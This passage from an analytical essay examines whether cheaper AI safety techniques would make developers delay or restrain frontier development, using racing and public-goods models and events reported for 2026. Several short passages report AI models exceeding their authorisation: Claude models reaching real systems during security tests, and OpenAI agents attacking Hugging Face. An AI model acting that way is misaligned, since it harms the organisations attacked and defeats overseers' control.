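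Research may also need more computing time as faults become harder to observe. Chen and colleagues' agents could test 150 methods in about 75 processor-hours because each test took half an hour. If a fault appeared only after three days of the model working, the same search would take 10,800 processor-hours. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

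Adequate protection also involves costs that cheaper filters do not reduce, such as the cost of secure environments for security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet.

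## Whether cheaper safety would lead AI developers to hold back

A developer can add precautions to a model, or it can hold back by delaying the model, slowing its research or deciding not to build the model. Cheaper safety techniques make precautions more attractive, but they may do little to encourage holding back. They can also discourage it, because a company that is delaying a model until it can control the model will release it once it can. Several objections to applying Hale's argument to AI come from this difference.

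### How developers' efforts add up

Each tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids does some good whatever other countries emit, but one careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts public goods by how individual efforts combine, and AI Impacts (2016) applied his categories to AI. The examples in the last column come from AI Impacts and from Blomquist and colleagues.

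| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Everyone's total effort | Climate mitigation, protecting the ozone layer | Common standards for assessing safety |
| Best-shot | The single best effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Working out how to align a very powerful system |
| Weakest-link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Basic safeguards wherever people develop or use AI |
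| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from something | Not using or spreading nuclear weapons | Not racing, and not seizing the gains for one country |

Accident risks can add up much like emissions. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is then about 18%. If nine developers adopt a precaution that cuts their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 3.8%, or to about 2% if the tenth adopts it too. The first nine therefore remove about four-fifths of the risk, though they would remove less if the tenth had the most dangerous system.

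Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the attacker chooses which system to use. If nine chatbots refuse to help a terrorist, he can try a tenth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection against cyberattacks if its competitors release systems that criminals can exploit. The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, so making those filters cheaper hardly helps.

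Weakest-link problems do have one advantage over climate change, which is that nobody can free-ride. Suppose ten developers each gain 3 if all of them adopt a safeguard and nothing if even one does not. At a cost of 1, a developer that is sure of the other nine gains 2 by adopting. If each of the others adopts with probability *p*, adopting pays when

3p⁹ > 1

or when *p* is above about 89%. If the cost falls to 0.3, *p* has to be above only 77%. But a single developer that gains less than the safeguard costs can still leave everyone unprotected, while in Hale's model each new participant does some good. Barrett's remedy for such problems is a universal minimum standard, which is easier to impose when the safeguard is cheap.

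### When safer technology makes racers bolder

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. Whether AI developers would do so depends on what the improvement changes.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, so *e*, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

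Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance when

se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en)

with *s* never above 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, it is zero.

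With a better safety technique, precautions might slow a team down less. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* instead of 1, the formula becomes s = μ/(ekn). In the two-team case, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33% when *k* is 0.75, and to zero when it is 0.5. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the danger falls whenever teams have less to gain by skimping on safety.

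Alternatively, the technique might make skipping precautions less dangerous without making precautions cheaper. Suppose a team that takes no precautions has a less than 100% chance of causing a disaster, and the risk still falls in proportion to *s*. The two-team race then has the following results.

| Chance of disaster without precautions | Safety level that teams choose | Overall chance of disaster |
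|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |

At first, the teams give up precautions faster than the technology becomes safer, so the overall risk rises. Once they have no precautions left to give up, further safety improvements reduce the risk. Safety researchers would have to cut the technology's danger by more than half before the race became safer than it was at the start.

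*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found a similar pattern in a race between two states that can also wait. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing. A state that waits may learn more, but its rival may win in the meantime.

In one of their examples, one state is a step ahead, enmity is 0.3, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states can be content to wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states would deploy the powerful version if it caught up. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore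 make both states stop waiting and deploy the most powerful version they have.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety improvements reliably reduce the total risk only when the technology is already safe enough for both sides to deploy its most powerful version. Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they will take large risks anyway. Better safety knowledge is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who are still somewhat cautious and may become less so. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, and might also work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

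By the same reasoning, safety research should mostly help with models that AI companies already release as soon as they are ready. The danger of risk compensation is greatest for systems that companies are still reluctant to deploy.

It is also unclear how closely people adjust to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more cautious when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just chosen it or they had fallen behind.

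If developers behave like these players, they will compensate less for a safety improvement than the models predict. But the players seemed somewhat bolder when the maximum risk was only 10%, so a large improvement might still make developers bolder. Fernández Domingos and Han examined rivals' behaviour only after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses, so those findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

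### Safety methods that make models more useful

Safety methods that also improve the product, as training from human feedback did, may speed up the race between AI developers. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, research into how models work internally could help people supervise AI, but also build riskier applications. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as safety work.

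Whether such a method helps overall depends on how much time it costs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that safety researchers keep learning as AI develops. In the baseline, each additional month of their work makes every later stage of development about 8% less dangerous. A method that made AI 10% safer but brought each stage forward by two months would therefore leave each stage about 7% more dangerous than before. The method would break even if it saved a little over five weeks. (This is only a rough comparison, because faster progress also shortens the time that people spend with each dangerous model.)

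A defender of such methods can reply that developers would probably have found the useful part anyway. If human feedback would have reached chatbots six months later without safety researchers, those researchers are responsible for at most six months of extra speed, not for everything chatbots have done since. Developers can also gain from safety work that doesn't make a model more powerful. For example, a reliable audit trail may lower a hospital's insurance costs without helping anyone train the next model.

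### The prize for winning

Unlike households that bought solar panels, AI developers may be competing for a single prize, and a developer that holds back risks losing it to a rival.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to win a prize worth 100. If only one delays its system by four months, its chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 10. Each delay also cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Each developer would lose 200 in a catastrophe, so a delay by either one is worth 6 to each. The table shows one developer's gain or loss compared with the case where neither delays.

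| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 12 | −4 |
| Developer does not delay | 16 | 0 |

The choice of whether to delay is a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, and the price of safety filters does not affect its payoffs. If filters were free, both developers would use them, but neither would delay.

Judging by Gan's model, this problem could be large. When three identical developers race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, the same figures as in Gan's model of a single developer. If a common rule set the share of computing power used for research into stronger models at the level best for the three together, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of everyone's computing power, without slowing the race, would reduce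 the chance only to 53.6%. If just one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than under a common rule.

The model is weaker evidence that the prize causes the race. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the attraction of winning at whatever level makes developers race that fast, so anything else that hurries them, such as investors' impatience, would count as an effect of the prize. The prize accounts for an average of 65% of the extra risk from racing in the main case, but 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

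The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the incentive to defect shrinks over time in climate politics but not in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most kinds of mental work. As the planet warms, there is less to gain from polluting, whereas a lead in AI may grow. The post also gives a good reply to this argument, that winning the race is worthwhile only if the winner can control the AGI it has built.

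In the two-developer example, suppose the winner has only a 30% chance of keeping control, and the prize is worth nothing otherwise. The prize is then worth 30 on average, so a developer that delays alone loses 3 instead of 10. Delaying still avoids risk worth 6, so the developer would delay even if its rival did not. If better alignment techniques raised the chance of control to 80%, the developer would lose 8 by delaying alone, and it would race again. Evidence that AI is hard to control can therefore encourage developers to delay, and progress in controlling it can weaken that incentive.

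A leader might also offer technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Cash payments can fail because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

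Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although they acknowledge that alliances also helped limit the number. Hale thought nuclear proliferation did not fit his model, but the treaty suggests that sharing technology can still support restraint in that case, as part of a bargain in which each side can respond if the other cheats.

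### Speed and secrecy

Solar modules took more than three decades to become cheap, and AI developers may have much less time. In Gan's 18-month racing scenario, the second half of the progress in capability happens in about the last three months, which account for three-quarters of the danger. If a developer needs six months to publish a safety method and see others adopt it, there is time for three such rounds over the full 18 months, but the last three months are too short to complete one.

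Software can spread much faster than factories, though, and Anthropic's filters became far cheaper in about a year. Developers can also complete many rounds before the most dangerous period begins, as long as methods that work on today's models keep working on stronger ones. Methods that need long trials or new regulators will be harder to speed up.

Companies may also keep their methods secret. A country can buy a solar panel without learning how to make it, but a developer usually needs to know how a safety method works to copy it. Suppose a method costs 4 to develop and attracts customers worth 6 if only the inventor offers it, but 2 if everyone does. The company will develop the method only if it can keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as a public good could discourage private investment for this reason. They add that governments might keep safety tools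 to themselves to stay ahead of other countries.

In this example, a government or charity could solve the problem by paying the inventor a little over 4 to publish the method. The payment would cover the sales lost to competitors, and the other developers would get the method free. The inventor could instead sell the safeguard as a service, which would spread its use without revealing how it works. Some secrecy may also be sensible, since a detailed description of a filter can help attackers get around it.

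Sharing safety methods is different from telling rivals how close a company is to a breakthrough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster in the two-team race rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own and each other's capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Gan, however, finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability discoveries immediately. The results differ because the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can still win by taking more risk, whereas nobody in Gan's example can get ahead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals.

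### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. By about the same time, the company had cut the computing overhead of its filters to about 1%. It kept the filters, which now needed little extra computing, but dropped a pledge that might have made it fall behind. The prize objection predicts this choice, which is hard to explain by the cost of safeguards. The new position also allows for reciprocity, since a company that fears falling behind might pause if its rivals did.

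OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

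Fear of harm is the most direct explanation, because the decision followed a failed test. Reputation probably mattered as well. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that the company was already under political pressure, which another incident would have increased. Neither explanation involves cheaper safety. With a cheap way to keep the model within its limits, OpenAI would presumably have released it rather than held back, though that might have been a good outcome.

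In March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that governments might coordinate on AI only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl, but stressed that crises do not reliably produce good rules. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. The accord may have been a response to the attack, but the timing does not prove it.

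Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company to check its systems, are the closest of the three cases to Hale's model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic committed to accepting them whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

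Anthropic made its promise first, and OpenAI followed without payment or penalty. But nothing suggests that Anthropic's promise had made evaluators cheaper for OpenAI. OpenAI more likely wanted to reciprocate, or to avoid looking less careful than Anthropic. Both promises were also small commitments compared with a pause, since an evaluator can inspect a model without delaying it. To attribute restraint to falling costs, researchers would need cases in which companies held models back for longer after testing became cheaper, without a recent accident or a rival's promise to explain the change.

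### Which kinds of restraint cheaper safety could bring

| Kind of restraint | Effect of cheaper safety techniques | What else it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, monitoring and testing a company's own models | Often enough, if customers value the result | A small penalty or a mandate if they do not |
| Using a safer design for a particular job | Enough if it leaves customers better off overall | Liability for the harm that riskier designs cause |
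| Blocking misuse across the industry | Makes a minimum standard easier to meet | Enforcement against the last holdouts |
| Delaying a release | Helps if it shortens the delay | Agreement between close rivals |
| Slowing research | Little, and may weaken the reason to slow down | A common rule and a way to check compliance |
| Not building a dangerous system | May weaken it, by making the system seem safe enough | A ban, or a substitute that earns nearly as much |

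Delay is the most promising of the harder cases, because better tools can shorten it. In the example with a prize of 100, a four-month delay costs a developer 10 and saves it 6 in avoided risk. If better tests could find the same faults in one month, and the cost fell in proportion, the delay would cost only 2.5, and the developer would run the tests even if its rival did not. A cheaper filter would save the developer money but would not change this decision, so researchers who want developers to wait should work on faster tests as well as cheaper safeguards.

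Slowing research is different because its benefit is the extra time safety researchers get to learn, so a shorter delay provides less benefit. Cheaper monitoring could still help by making a common rule easier to check. For example, embedded evaluators could report whether a company was staying within an agreed limit on computing power for research. Developers or governments would still have to agree on the limit.

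Emergency planning has a more ordinary free-rider problem. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Preparing benefits the whole industry, but whoever does the work bears the cost, so developers invest too little. Mengesha proposes shared protocols and advance commitments like those in nuclear safety and pandemic planning. Cheaper tools would reduce the cost of preparing, but each company would still prefer that others paid for it.
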